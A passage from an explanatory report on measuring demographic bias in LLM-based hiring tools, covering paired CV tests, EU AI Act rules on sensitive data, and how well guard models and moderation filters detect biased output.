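White candidates had the lowest average rating under both kinds of advertisement. Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe the second column as a penalty for candidates who aren't White, since their ratings fell furthest, but the "cultural fit" wording mostly removed an advantage that the inclusive wording had given those candidates. Mistral was the exception, rating the other groups 1.27 points below White candidates with the "cultural fit" advertisements, a gap hidden by the average across models.

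The gender results also need careful interpretation, because the larger gap between women and men was in women's favour. For advertisements with words like "collaborative", women's average rating was 7.53 and men's was 7.11, which put women 0.42 points ahead. For those with words like "competitive", women's average was 6.72 and men's was 6.85, which put women 0.13 points behind. Women's ratings changed much more than men's between the two types of advertisement.

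A company that tested only one style of advertisement could find a large gap, no gap or a gap in the other direction, depending on the style it chose. Kitahara and Yamaguchi recommend checking every advertisement before publication. The employer would scan it for loaded vocabulary, run it through the model with a range of candidate profiles, convert the ratings into selection rates, apply the four-fifths rule and keep a record of the results. The cut-off used to convert ratings into selection rates can decide the outcome. If one group averages 8.4 and another 7.2, a cut-off of 8 may produce a very low ratio between their selection rates, whereas a cut-off of 5 may select nearly everyone.

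Keita and colleagues took 2,484 anonymised CVs and made 12 versions of each, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. They asked five models to estimate a salary, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training. The average estimate was higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role, by between 0.98% and 2.82%.

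These versions differed in more than the name. The male CVs had "Mr.", "he/him" and words such as "decisive", and the female CVs had "Mrs." or "Ms.", "she/her" and words such as "empathetic". To separate the effects, Keita and colleagues also made mixed versions of 300 of the CVs, with a man's name above the female-coded description and a woman's name above the male-coded one.

For the ordinary recruiter, a man's name, title and pronouns alone raised the estimate by $911 to $1,208 in three of four models. For the senior expert, they raised it only in Llama, by $1,731. The male-coded description raised it in all eight cases, by $824 to $2,245. If the hiring company responded to the original gap by deleting names, titles and pronouns, much of the gap could therefore remain. The section on changing the inputs covers a study of anonymised CVs. A test that changes several cues at once shows how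 the product handles realistic applications, but the company has to change each cue separately to learn what to fix.

### Scores, summaries and rankings

A yes-or-no answer can hide a change in the model's assessment. Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's CV, and MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 out of 100. Adding three preferred qualifications to the original CV raised the average to 81.2. When they asked for a decision instead of a score, the model shortlisted every version every time. A yes-or-no answer can hide the effect of a candidate's name in the same way. A company can test for that effect by asking the model for scores, even if its customers see only a recommendation, though the model's scores and recommendations may not be consistent with each other.

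When the outputs are scores, the company subtracts one from the other within each pair and averages the differences. A paired t-test then replaces McNemar's test. It divides the average difference by its standard error, a measure of how much that average would vary by chance. The company should also look at the largest individual differences. Roy and colleagues compared surnames associated with India's Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which have constitutional protection, to other Indian surnames. They found no significant difference on average. But after they removed two qualifications from one CV, GPT-OSS-120B gave "Pooja Nadar" 55 and "Pooja Duraisamy" 78, although both had scored 85 before. They picked out such cases after seeing the results, and other cases went the opposite way, so they may reflect instability more than caste bias.

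Written summaries have no single score. Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, measured five properties of CV summaries that might influence a recruiter: how easy they were to read, how long they took to read, how positive and how subjective they were, and how much regard they showed for the applicant. A separate exercise with HR staff supported the choice of measures. They then calculated how often a change of race or gender made a significant difference:

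violation rate = (number of significant paired t-tests) / (number of paired t-tests).

The rate was at or near zero for gender in all six models. For race, it was highest in Mixtral 8x7B, where it averaged 16.8%. The measures cover tone and readability, so they could miss a summary that leaves out an applicant's best qualification.

Some recruitment products rank applicants before anyone reads a CV. An embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers, can do this by measuring how close each CV is to the job advertisement. Seshadri and colleagues took the top n CVs for a job, changed the name on each one and counted how many dropped out:

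exclusion = (number of top-n CVs that rank below n after the change) / n.

When the new name suggested a different race or gender, an average of 46% of the top five dropped out. Replacing one White woman's name with another's had a similar effect, and changing only the line breaks removed 73% of the top five in Mistral's embedding model. Much of the exclusion was due to models that reacted to almost any change, so the 46% figure alone would overstate discrimination.

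A test of rankings therefore needs a baseline, which the company can get by swapping names within the same group and making a few harmless edits. It can then check whether changing the group alters the rankings more than those changes do. Comparing the two directions of a swap can also help. In Mistral's model, replacing men's names with women's pushed out 63% of the top five, while replacing women's with men's pushed out 28%. General instability would probably affect both about equally, so the difference suggests a preference for men's names.

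A product that does several of these things needs a test for each. Keita and colleagues found the salary gap in every model, but the models recommended nearly the same jobs to men and women, with a few more managerial titles for men. In written recommendations, the models used warmer adjectives for women and more assertive ones for men, largely because the models repeated words from the CVs.

### What names and invented CVs leave out

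Names are convenient cues, but Keita and colleagues point out that they can also suggest education, income and citizenship, and Seshadri and colleagues add age, class and region. If the assistant prefers one set of names, it might be responding to social class as well as race. The applicant loses the interview either way, but the company may misunderstand why. The company can reduce this problem by choosing names from a range of social backgrounds within each group.

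The model may also fail to identify the group that a CV is meant to suggest. Keita and colleagues tested this on four models, with the names, affiliations and languages all visible. The models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions correctly at least 98.5% of the time. They identified Native American versions correctly in 48% of answers and White versions in only 8%, mostly because they answered that the group was unclear. A finding of no bias against Native American applicants would be weak evidence if the model hadn't identified them as Native American. The company can run the same check by asking the model, in a separate conversation, which group the applicant seems to belong to.

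Artificial tests can also exaggerate bias. Kitahara and Yamaguchi gave models a candidate's race or gender but no qualifications, so little else could influence the output. They acknowledge that the effects they measured are probably larger than those for full CVs.

But a simple test can also miss a bias that appears in use. Real CVs mention clubs, awards and volunteering, which can reinforce what a name suggests. When Seshadri and colleagues changed these details along with the name, exclusion rose by a further 16 points for changes from White to Black, but by only 3 points in the other direction. Keita and colleagues also cite a hiring experiment, covered in a later section, in which adding realistic context revealed gaps of up to 12 points. Other biases may emerge only over several turns of a conversation, so a test of single requests would miss them.

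A test is more useful the more closely it matches the product. The hiring company should use its own system prompt, its customers' advertisements and full-length CVs, even if a simpler test would be easier to interpret. The groups it compares should also fit the place where customers hire. Lists of distinctively Black and White American names would be little use to an employer in India, where caste may matter more.

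### When the model refuses to answer

Developers train many models to decline questions that invite stereotypes. A refusal may be the right answer, but it leaves a gap in the data. Gao and colleagues, for example, excluded responses that contained neither "yes" nor "no".

Suppose the hiring assistant receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups. It assesses everyone in group A and recommends 600. In group B, it recommends 540, rejects 260 and refuses to assess 200. Group B's recommendation rate is 67.5% (540 of 800) if the company leaves out the refusals, but 54% if it counts all applicants. Group A's rate is 60% either way, so the choice changes which group has the higher rate. If applicants whom the assistant refuses to assess get no interview, the rate for all applicants better describes what happened to the group. The company should count refusals as a separate result and compare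 refusal rates between groups.

Some tests produce so many refusals that hardly any answers remain. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (Hirota, Boone and colleagues, 2026) examines models that accept images as well as text. Older tests show such a model a photograph and ask questions such as whether the person is a CEO or a secretary. On 300 questions from each of four tests, GPT-5 refused between 49% and 97%, depending on the test, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused between 81% and 100%. A low bias score on the few remaining answers would be weak evidence of how biased the model is.

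Hirota and colleagues, at Nvidia, avoided refusals by giving models tasks unrelated to the appearance of the person in an attached photograph. A note such as "I've attached my photo" implied that the person was the user. The tasks were to write a story about an imaginary character, explain an academic term and answer exam questions. None of the five models they checked refused. An unbiased model writing the story could ignore the photograph, or perhaps match the character's gender to the user's, but the character's job should not depend on the user's race or gender.

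A second language model extracted each character's job, personality and other attributes from the stories. The stories were then scored from 0 to 100 by how far the results for different groups of users departed from an even split. For explanations, the second model judged which version was more technical, and for exam questions, accuracy was compared.

All 20 models tested showed differences. Stories for men featured more mechanics, while stories for women featured more nurses. GPT-5 scored 14.5 for gender and 16.8 for race on the stories, but only 0.5 and 0.4 on the exam questions. The average across all models was 27.2 for stories, 4.7 for explanations and 1.5 for exam questions. Even an unbiased model would score slightly above zero, because two finite sets of stories always differ somewhat by chance.

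A model's bias in one task poorly predicted its bias in another, with correlations between −0.11 and 0.21. A company whose product gives career advice therefore can't rely on a published bias score for storytelling. It can instead adapt the method, as Hirota and colleagues suggest, by attaching different users' photographs to the same career question.

The method avoids refusals by measuring instead whether a model treats users differently, so it can't establish how the model would have responded about the person in the original photograph. The hiring assistant's user is the recruiter, but the person at risk of discrimination is the applicant. Attaching photographs of recruiters might reveal a bias, but the company would still need a paired test of applicants.

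### Data on real applicants

A paired test needs no personal data, because the company invents the applicants and assigns their groups. To check outcomes for real applicants, the company has to know which groups they belong to. For example, an employer comparing a year of recommendations by ethnicity needs its applicants' ethnicity, which it may never have asked for.

Such a comparison can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, such as a penalty for career breaks that falls mostly on one group. It is harder to interpret than a paired test, because real applicants also differ in their qualifications. The two methods work best together, because when the live results show an unexplained gap, the company can build pairs that isolate a possible cause.

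EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data. These include racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, trade-union membership, health and sexual orientation, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's annotated copy of *Article 4a*. Sex and age are not on the list, so comparing men and women faces fewer legal obstacles than comparing ethnic groups.

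The European Union's AI Act originally made an exception for bias detection only for providers of high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published on July 24, 2026, moved the exception to a new Article 4a and extended it. The regulation's stated reason is that harmful bias can also result from what deployers do and can arise in systems outside the high-risk category.

The Act classes recruitment as high-risk, so the software company, as the system's provider, comes under Article 4a(1). The employer, as the deployer in the Act's sense, comes under Article 4a(2), which is new. Article 4a(2) also covers providers and deployers of AI systems that aren't high-risk, such as an ordinary customer-service chatbot.

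Under Article 4a(2), these organisations may "exceptionally" use sensitive data if it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias that is likely to harm health and safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must also meet all six conditions in the first paragraph, as set out in Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
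- Technical limits prevent reuse of the data, and the organisation protects it with up-to-date security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
- Only authorised people bound by confidentiality can see the data, and the organisation documents their access.
- The organisation does not pass the data to other parties or let them see it.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
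- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

The first condition in effect requires the employer to try the paired test first. Invented CVs are synthetic data, so an employer that hasn't tried them would struggle to show that it needs data on its applicants' real ethnicity. The ban on sharing could cause difficulties when several companies make a product together. Read literally, it would stop the employer from sending the ethnicity data to the software company, which is better placed to investigate. The employer might have to do the comparison itself and share only the totals.

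The deletion rule also complicates retesting. Bias test results go out of date when the model changes, so an employer that has corrected a bias and deleted the data may need to collect it again.

These limits reflect concerns that regulators raised before the law passed. In January 2026, the EU's data protection bodies recommended allowing such processing only when strictly necessary, within a clearly defined scope and with robust safeguards, according to the National Law Review.

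Under Article 4a(2), the employer may test its own results for unequal treatment now, but the article states that it creates no obligation to detect or correct bias. The software company, as a provider of a high-risk system, has a separate duty under Article 10 to look for bias and address it. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the obligations for high-risk systems of this kind take effect on December 2, 2027, 16 months later than originally planned.

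## What output filters and blocking rules catch and miss

A paired test can reveal that the hiring assistant is biased, but it doesn't stop biased answers, so companies usually add an output filter. How well the filter works depends on what its maker designed it to detect and on whether the bias shows in a single answer.

### How filters work

The simplest filter is a blocking rule that searches the answer for listed words or patterns. Such rules are fast and easy to explain, but they miss context and paraphrase, as Nguyen, Kavumba and colleagues (2025) point out in a survey, *Foundation Models as Guardrails*. If the software company blocked the word "mother", the rule would stop the assistant's remark about the mother of small children, but also praise for an applicant who ran a charity for new mothers. It would miss "her family commitments may limit her travel".

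A trained classifier learns from labelled examples instead of a list. IBM's *Filtering foundation model content with AI guardrails* describes one that runs by default on watsonx, the company's AI platform. The classifier splits the text into sentences and scores each one from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to contain hate, abuse or profanity. The score depends on how the words relate to each other, so an insult can set off the filter without containing a listed word. But prejudice can be spread over two sentences that might each pass on their own, such as "She has two small children. The role needs someone without distractions."

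A guard model is a language model trained as a filter. Meta's Llama Guard reads the user's message and the answer, then returns "safe" or "unsafe" with codes for the categories violated, according to *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026). Granite Guardian, a family of guard models from IBM, gives a yes or no for a chosen criterion and can write out its reasoning first. A deployer can supply its own criterion, such as "the assessment mentions the applicant's family", but IBM warns that custom criteria need testing.

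A general-purpose language model can do the same job if the deployer gives it a written policy. Databricks' *Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints* describes a service of this kind, still in beta, in which customers write a policy of up to 5,000 characters. The service sends the evaluating model only the text of the answer, without the system prompt or the earlier conversation. In the hiring assistant's case, the evaluating model never receives the CV, so the filter cannot detect the error if an assessment wrongly states that an applicant lacks payroll experience.

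Most of these filters need a threshold. On IBM's platform, customers choose the score at which the filter acts. A threshold of 0.2 catches more harmful text but also more harmless text, a threshold of 0.8 does the reverse, and setting it to 1 turns the filter off. Amazon's filter sorts text into four levels of confidence that it is harmful, and customers choose a strength, as AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains:

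| Filter strength | Blocks text classed as harmful with | Lets through |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Everything |
| Low | High confidence | Medium, low or no confidence |
| Medium | High or medium confidence | Low or no confidence |
| High | High, medium or low confidence | No confidence |

A high setting therefore makes Amazon's filter strict and IBM's lenient. Databricks also has the evaluating model give a confidence score, but blocks anything the model flags, however low the score.

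Some scores measure severity instead of confidence. AWS's *GuardrailChecksContentFilterResultEntry* describes a check that returns a severity score from 0 to 1 in each of five categories, including hate and insults. Stereotypes are often mild, so a sentence containing one could score high on confidence but low on severity, and a rule that blocks only severe content would let it through.

Once an answer crosses the threshold, the product can block it. IBM replaces the flagged text with a short notice that potentially harmful text has been removed. Databricks returns an error, and does the same if the check itself fails or times out. The filter can also rewrite the answer, which Databricks calls "sanitizing". Nguyen and colleagues describe a tool called Guardrails AI that can prompt the model repeatedly until its answer passes every check. The filter can also record the problem and let the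 answer through. AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters* describes this option, and Databricks offers it too. It lets a company measure how often a filter would be triggered before it affects any customers.

### Few products name social bias

A filter labelled "harmful content" may not cover a politely worded stereotype. For its hate filter, IBM defines hate speech as showing an "intent to hurt, humiliate, or insult" members of a group. The remark about the mother shows no such intent, so a classifier that applied this definition perfectly would not flag it.

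Amazon's definition is wider. According to AWS's *GuardrailContentFilterConfig*, its "hate" category includes any statement that "discriminates" against a person on the basis of an identity such as gender or religion. The remark about the mother arguably fits this definition, but the company would have to test whether the classifier catches sentences like it.

| Filter | Closest category | Checks the model's answers? |
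|---|---|---|
| IBM watsonx, default filter | Hate speech, abuse and profanity | Yes |
| IBM watsonx, Granite Guardian filter | Social bias | No, only the user's input |
| Granite Guardian, run by the deployer | Social bias | Yes |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Hate, including discriminatory statements | Yes |
| Databricks, "unsafe content" template | Hate speech and harassment | Yes |
| Databricks, custom policy | Whatever the customer writes | Yes |

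Granite Guardian is the only one of these that names social bias as a separate category, defined as prejudice based on identity or characteristics. *Granite Guardian*, the paper that introduced it, presents its broad coverage, including social bias, as an advantage over existing open-source guard models. But on watsonx it works only on user input, and IBM leaves it off by default. A company that switched it on there could block a recruiter's prejudiced question, but to check the assistant's answers it would have to run the model itself or through another service. The current version is 4.1, according to IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security*. In its documentation for the models, IBM gives no accuracy figure for social bias and says they were trained and tested only on English.

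### How much biased text filters catch

*Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias* (Majumdar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed test of such filters on biased text. The test uses 46,781 English texts, about 70% of them biased, drawn from twelve existing datasets. The texts range from hateful social media posts to invented sentences about women and men at work. The test covers bias based on nine characteristics, including gender, race, religion, age and disability.

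Two error rates describe how a filter performs. The false negative rate is the share of biased texts that it lets through, and the false positive rate is the share of unbiased texts that it wrongly flags. The F1 score combines both kinds of error in one number:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP counts the biased texts that the filter flags, FP the unbiased texts that it flags, and FN the biased texts that it misses. On a scale of 0 to 100, a filter that makes no errors scores 100, and one that catches no biased texts scores 0.

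| Model | Biased texts missed | Unbiased texts flagged | F1 | Time per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, no examples | 44.0% | 18.4% | 69 | 0.31 s |
| Llama Guard 3, ten examples | 35.9% | 18.6% | 75 | 0.37 s |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no examples | 10.8% | 68.6% | 84 | 0.31 s |
| Llama 3.1 70B, no examples | 15.3% | 52.7% | 83 | 0.55 s |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 4.7% | 22.5% | 94 | 0.10 s |

The two Llama 3.1 models are general-purpose models given a written policy on bias. Their F1 scores are much higher than Llama Guard's, but they flagged most of the unbiased texts. So many texts in the collection are biased that a filter flagging every text would score about 82, and the two models scored only slightly higher. In a product where most answers are unbiased, they would be nearly useless without further work.

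Examples in the prompt helped Llama Guard only if they were relevant. It missed 35.9% of biased texts when given ten examples chosen for their similarity to the text being checked, but 48.8% when given ten chosen at random, which was worse than with no examples. A deployer that adds examples to a filter's prompt should therefore take them from its own product.

Llama Guard detects some kinds of bias much better than others, which its average score does not show. The table gives F1 scores for Llama Guard with ten examples and for DeBERTa, a smaller language model that Majumdar and colleagues fine-tuned to detect bias.

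| Dataset | Kind of text | Llama Guard 3 | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | Hateful and offensive posts | 90 | 91 |
| ToxiGen | Machine-written toxic text | 84 | 83 |
| RedditBias | Stereotypes in online comments | 67 | 85 |
| StereoSet | Stereotyped statements | 36 | 77 |
| BBQ | Short stories with a stereotyped conclusion | 17 | 95 |
| BEC-Pro | Sentences linking gender and occupation | 0 | 100 |

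Llama Guard detects open hostility well and most of the stereotypes badly. This is a problem for business products because their models seldom write insults but might well write that a Hispanic professor came to the country illegally, a statement labeled as biased in StereoSet.

The lowest scores partly reflect how the datasets define bias. In one BBQ story, a Muslim man goes to a party to pick up drunk women while a Sikh man looks after the guests. The text ends with the conclusion that the Muslim man was more likely to have harassed a woman. This follows from the story, but the dataset labels it biased because it labels conclusions by whether they match a stereotype or go against one. Similarly, the policy that Majumdar and colleagues wrote for the models lists "The woman is cooking" as an example of bias.

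One sentence about a woman cooking is fine on its own, but it becomes evidence of bias if a model writes such sentences much more often about women than about men. A filter that blocked every such sentence would also block accurate answers about women who cook. Llama Guard's score of 0 on BEC-Pro is therefore a less serious failure than it looks, and its score of 36 on StereoSet is probably more relevant to a deployer.

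DeBERTa's score of 94 should also be discounted. Majumdar and colleagues trained it on just over half of their collection and tested it on the rest, after removing 3,657 texts that closely resembled others in the training portion. But both portions came from the same twelve datasets, so the model had learned each dataset's style and its rules for what counts as biased. Llama Guard had no such training. Fine-tuning on labelled examples therefore appears to work much better than using a guard model unmodified, provided the examples resemble what the filter will later receive. A recruitment company would have to collect and label its own assistant's assessments.

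None of the texts came from a product in use. Majumdar and colleagues were looking for ways to audit training data, and they note that developers built guard models to moderate conversations instead.

### Tests on model answers

*Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* comes closer to a deployer's situation because it tested guard models on answers that language models wrote. The paper mainly studies whether compressing a model to save memory changes its bias. To check the filter used to measure this, a graduate student labelled 400 answers without seeing the filter's results and found 31% of them biased.

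The student agreed with Llama Guard 3 on 69.5% of the answers the guard flagged and 85.8% of those it passed. For Qwen3Guard, a newer guard model from Alibaba, the figures were 92.6% and 82.2%.

Those percentages start from the filter's verdicts, but a deployer also needs to know what share of the biased answers gets through. That can be worked out. If Qwen3Guard flagged a share f of the answers, then the biased answers it flagged and the biased answers it passed must add up to 31%:

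0.926f + 0.178(1 − f) = 0.31,

which gives f ≈ 0.18. It follows that Qwen3Guard missed about 47% of the biased answers and wrongly flagged about 2% of the others. The same calculation for Llama Guard 3 gives about 32% and 13%. The newer model raises far fewer false alarms but lets more bias through, so it isn't simply better.

These estimates are rough because they rest on one person's labels and the sample deliberately included many answers on which compression had changed Llama Guard's classification. All of Llama Guard's flags were correct in conversations that tested for stereotyping, but only 60% were correct when the questions asked models to explain why a biased claim might be true.

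The study also checked how well the guard models detect a change between answers to the same question before and after compression. The student agreed with 77.5% of the changes indicated by Qwen3Guard's verdicts, compared with 92.6% of its flags on single answers. An error in either verdict can create a false difference or hide a real one. A company that uses a filter's verdicts to compare two versions of its product, or two groups of applicants, should expect the same problem.

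An "unsafe" verdict may also have nothing to do with bias. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared three guard models with four filters that developers use to clean training text. Among sentences that none of the four filters had flagged, 68.6% of Llama Guard's "unsafe" verdicts concerned intellectual property or privacy. Qwen3Guard's most common categories were non-violent crime and politically sensitive topics. A company that counts "unsafe" verdicts to measure bias could be counting other problems, so it should also record each verdict's category.

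The three guard models didn't agree closely either. Qwen3Guard's verdicts resembled those of a third model, MD-Judge, while Llama Guard's differed from both. Replacing one guard model with another can therefore change which answers customers receive, even if the foundation model stays the same.

### When biased answers are rare

Researchers often test filters on collections in which a third or more of the texts are biased. The share is probably much lower in most products, so a flag there is more likely to be a false alarm.

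Suppose the hiring assistant writes 10,000 assessments and 200 of them (2%) contain biased content. At the error rates Majumdar and colleagues measured without examples, Llama Guard 3 would catch 112 of the 200 and miss 88. It would also wrongly flag about 1,803 (18.4%) of the other 9,800. Only 6% of the 1,915 flagged assessments would be biased.

| Filter | Biased answers caught | Biased answers missed | Unbiased answers flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
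|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 112 | 88 | 1,803 | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 169 | 31 | 5,165 | 3% |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 191 | 9 | 2,205 | 8% |
| Qwen3Guard (estimate) | 105 | 95 | 185 | 36% |

The last row uses the error rates calculated above from the 400 model answers, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. It does show that a low false positive rate matters most when bias is rare. Even so, nearly two-thirds of Qwen3Guard's flags would be wrong, and it would miss almost half of the biased answers.

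If the company blocked everything that Llama Guard flagged, recruiters would receive 8,085 assessments, of which 88 would be biased. This would reduce the share of biased assessments from 2% to 1.1%, but it would also withhold almost a fifth of the unbiased ones. Retrying the blocked assessments until they passed would replace the missing ones. If every attempt had the same chance of being biased, though, the share would stay at 1.1%, because the filter would miss the same kinds of bias again. Having a person review the flagged assessments would be more accurate, but at two minutes each, the 1,915 reviews would take about 64 hours.

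The false positive rate for this product might be lower than 18.4%, because many of the unbiased texts in the benchmark are difficult cases that mention a group or discuss prejudice, and most CV assessments do neither. The company can find out by running the filter in logging mode on ordinary traffic and having people check the results. The checkers need to read some of the assessments that passed as well as those that were flagged, since any biased assessments the filter missed will be among those that passed. With 1.1% of the passed assessments biased, a sample of 500 would contain only about five or six biased ones, so even a careful check gives a rough estimate.

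### Bias that appears later in a conversation

Benchmark texts stand alone, but people often ask a chatbot several questions in a row. *DyMT-ESB* (Hida, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026) tested how bias develops over such conversations and whether a filter stops it.

The test used 240 stereotypes about age, appearance, disability, gender, race and religion. For each one, GPT-4o mini played the user and wrote questions that led towards the stereotype without stating it outright, taking the earlier answers into account. In one version of the test, it was instructed to write neutral questions, and in the other, to draw out bias as indirectly as possible. GPT-4o mini also judged the answers, labelling an answer as biased if it expressed the stereotype or made it seem reasonable.

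| Model | Conversations with a biased answer by turn 5, neutral questions | By turn 5, indirect questions | Further conversations by turn 10, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 16.3% | 23.8% | 9.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 14.6% | 22.1% | 8.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 25.8% | 11.3 |
| Phi-4 | 9.2% | 16.3% | 8.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.1% | 15.0% | 9.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 12.5% | 22.5% | 7.9 |

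When Hida and colleagues asked about each stereotype directly in a single question, only 1.7% to 12.9% of the answers were biased. Bias didn't increase steadily over the course of a conversation, and in 4.6% to 10% of conversations it returned after an unbiased answer.

Hida and colleagues then ran the finished conversations through ShieldGemma, a guard model from Google. If it scored either the question or the answer at 0.5 or higher, they treated the rest of the conversation as blocked. On an older test with more openly hostile questions, this blocked most conversations by the fifth turn. It blocked fewer on their own test, where the number rose gradually with each turn and biased answers remained in the conversations that continued. The study charts these filtered results without giving exact percentages for each turn.

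ShieldGemma's low scores may explain why so many biased answers got through. Across the six models, its average score for answers in the new test was between 0.05 and 0.10, far below the threshold. Unbiased answers pull that average down, so some biased answers may have scored much higher. Hida and colleagues used ShieldGemma's hate speech guideline, and an answer that politely agrees with a stereotype is not hate speech in the usual sense. A lower threshold would have blocked more of these answers, along with more harmless ones.

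People would disagree about whether some of the remaining answers are biased. Three of the researchers labelled 125 answers, and their majority label matched GPT-4o mini's 79% of the time. In one conversation, the user asked whether it was a valid concern that children are more trouble than they're worth, and the model replied that it was. Both the researchers and GPT-4o mini labelled the reply biased, but other readers might consider it a reasonable answer to a question about parenthood.

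A filter can miss bias if it reads only the latest message. The reply "Yes, that's a valid concern" is harmless unless it follows a prejudiced question. Databricks' service passes only the latest message to the filter, and the company acknowledges that the service can't detect patterns spread over several messages. Llama Guard can read the question with the answer, and IBM's documentation says that Granite Guardian can evaluate the last turn of a conversation. For a chatbot that holds long conversations, a deployer should choose a filter that reads the earlier messages and test it on whole conversations.

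### Why filters can't repair unequal treatment

The errors so far all concern biased content, which a better filter could in principle catch. But even a perfect content filter can miss unequal treatment.

In *TriEval* (2026), a judge model compared how four language models described people who differed in gender, race, religion, age or nationality, and found no bias in any of the models. Yet Llama 3 and Mistral always described male chief executives with traits such as confidence and decisiveness, and female chief executives with traits such as empathy and collaboration. The judge didn't flag the difference because the two kinds of description were about equally positive and professional. An output filter has even less information, since it never compares the two.

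The same limit applies to the hiring assistant's decisions. In the paired test described earlier, the assistant recommended 60% of the CVs with group A's names and 48% of those with group B's. As before, a "hold" counts as a rejection. The odds of a recommendation are the number of recommendations divided by the number of rejections:

- Group A: 600 / 400 = 1.5
- Group B: 480 / 520 ≈ 0.923

The odds ratio is 1.5 / 0.923 = 1.625. If the assistant treated both groups equally, it would be 1.

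Now add a filter that passes every recommendation but blocks 10% of the rejections in each group, perhaps because they contain harsh wording. Group A has 360 rejections left and group B has 468:

- Group A: 600 / 360 ≈ 1.667
- Group B: 480 / 468 ≈ 1.026

The odds ratio is still 1.625. To see why, let r be the chance that a recommendation passes the filter and s the chance that a rejection passes. Filtering multiplies the odds in both groups by r/s, which cancels out:

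(1.5 × r/s) / (0.923 × r/s) = 1.625.

This is true for any r and s above zero, so changing the threshold doesn't help. The result assumes that an answer's chance of passing depends on the decision in it but not on the applicant's group.

The recommendation rates do change, which can be misleading. After the filter blocks 10% of rejections, the rates among the remaining answers are 62.5% and 50.6%. If it blocked 90%, they would be 93.8% and 90.2%. The gap would shrink from 12 points to less than 4, and the ratio between the rates would be well above four-fifths, but only because the filter had removed most of the rejections from the count. The assistant wouldn't have recommended anyone else from group B. As with refusals, the company should therefore count all applicants.

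What happens to the blocked applicants matters more. If they get no interview, the rates among all applicants remain 60% and 48%. If the assistant reruns each blocked rejection once, with the same chance of a recommendation as before, group A's rate rises to 62.4% and group B's to 50.5%. The gap is still about 12 points because the same bias affects the second attempt. If a recruiter reviews the blocked cases fairly, the gap may narrow, but then the recruiter is correcting the bias.

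The assumption fails when a filter blocks one group's answers more often than another's for the same decision. Suppose it blocks 5% of group A's rejections and 20% of group B's. The odds ratio among the remaining answers falls to 1.37, although nobody in group B has gained a recommendation. If it instead blocks 5% of group A's recommendations and 20% of group B's, the odds ratio rises to 1.93, and group B loses recommendations that the assistant had made. The next section covers evidence that real filters make such uneven errors.

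The assumption can also fail in a way that could help group B, though probably not much. Some unfair rejections contain a prejudiced remark, and a filter that catches them will block more of group B's rejections than group A's. Suppose 30 of group B's 520 rejections contain such a remark. A filter with Llama Guard's false negative rate of 44% would catch about 17 of them. Even if a recruiter reversed all 17, group B's recommendation rate would rise only from 48% to 49.7%, and the gap would still be more than 10 points.

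The other rejections contain nothing the filter can detect. A program that tracked totals for each group could detect the gap and alert the company, but the totals wouldn't show which of group B's rejections were unfair.

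## When guardrails treat groups unequally

A filter's average error rate doesn't show which groups its errors affect. Suppose an applicant's CV lists volunteering for a gay youth charity, and the hiring assistant mentions this in a fair, favourable assessment. If the output filter treats the word "gay" as a sign of abuse, it may block that assessment but pass an otherwise identical one about an applicant who volunteered at a sailing club. The filter would then add unequal treatment that the model's answers didn't contain.

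### How a filter learns to distrust a word

A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled hateful or harmless. Many come from social media, where people often name a minority group to attack it. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) looked at HateXplain, a widely used collection of posts, and found that 85% of sentences containing neutral words for minority groups, such as "Muslim" or "women", were labelled hateful.

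If a classifier could use only the presence of one of these words, its best estimate of the chance that a sentence is hateful would be 0.85. The rest of the sentence should lower that estimate when the meaning is harmless, but the classifier was trained on few harmless sentences with these words.

A filter that relies on such words makes errors in both directions. It scores harmless mentions of a group too high and hostility that avoids the usual words too low. Dialect can have the same effect. Earlier research cited by Hartmann and colleagues found that features of African American English were more strongly associated with hate labels than features of White-aligned English. Reclaimed slurs and posts that quote an insult to condemn it also share vocabulary with abuse.

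### Five commercial filters

Hartmann and colleagues sent about five million queries to moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective API. They used four collections of English text that people had already labelled. The table compares HateXplain, a set of short and often openly hostile posts, with SBIC, which focuses on implied stereotypes.

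| Service | HateXplain: harmless flagged | HateXplain: hateful missed | SBIC: harmless flagged | SBIC: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 44.2% | 20.0% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google | 76.8% | 4.0% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 61.2% | 10.3% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI | 41.1% | 8.9% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | 42.3% | 20.6% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

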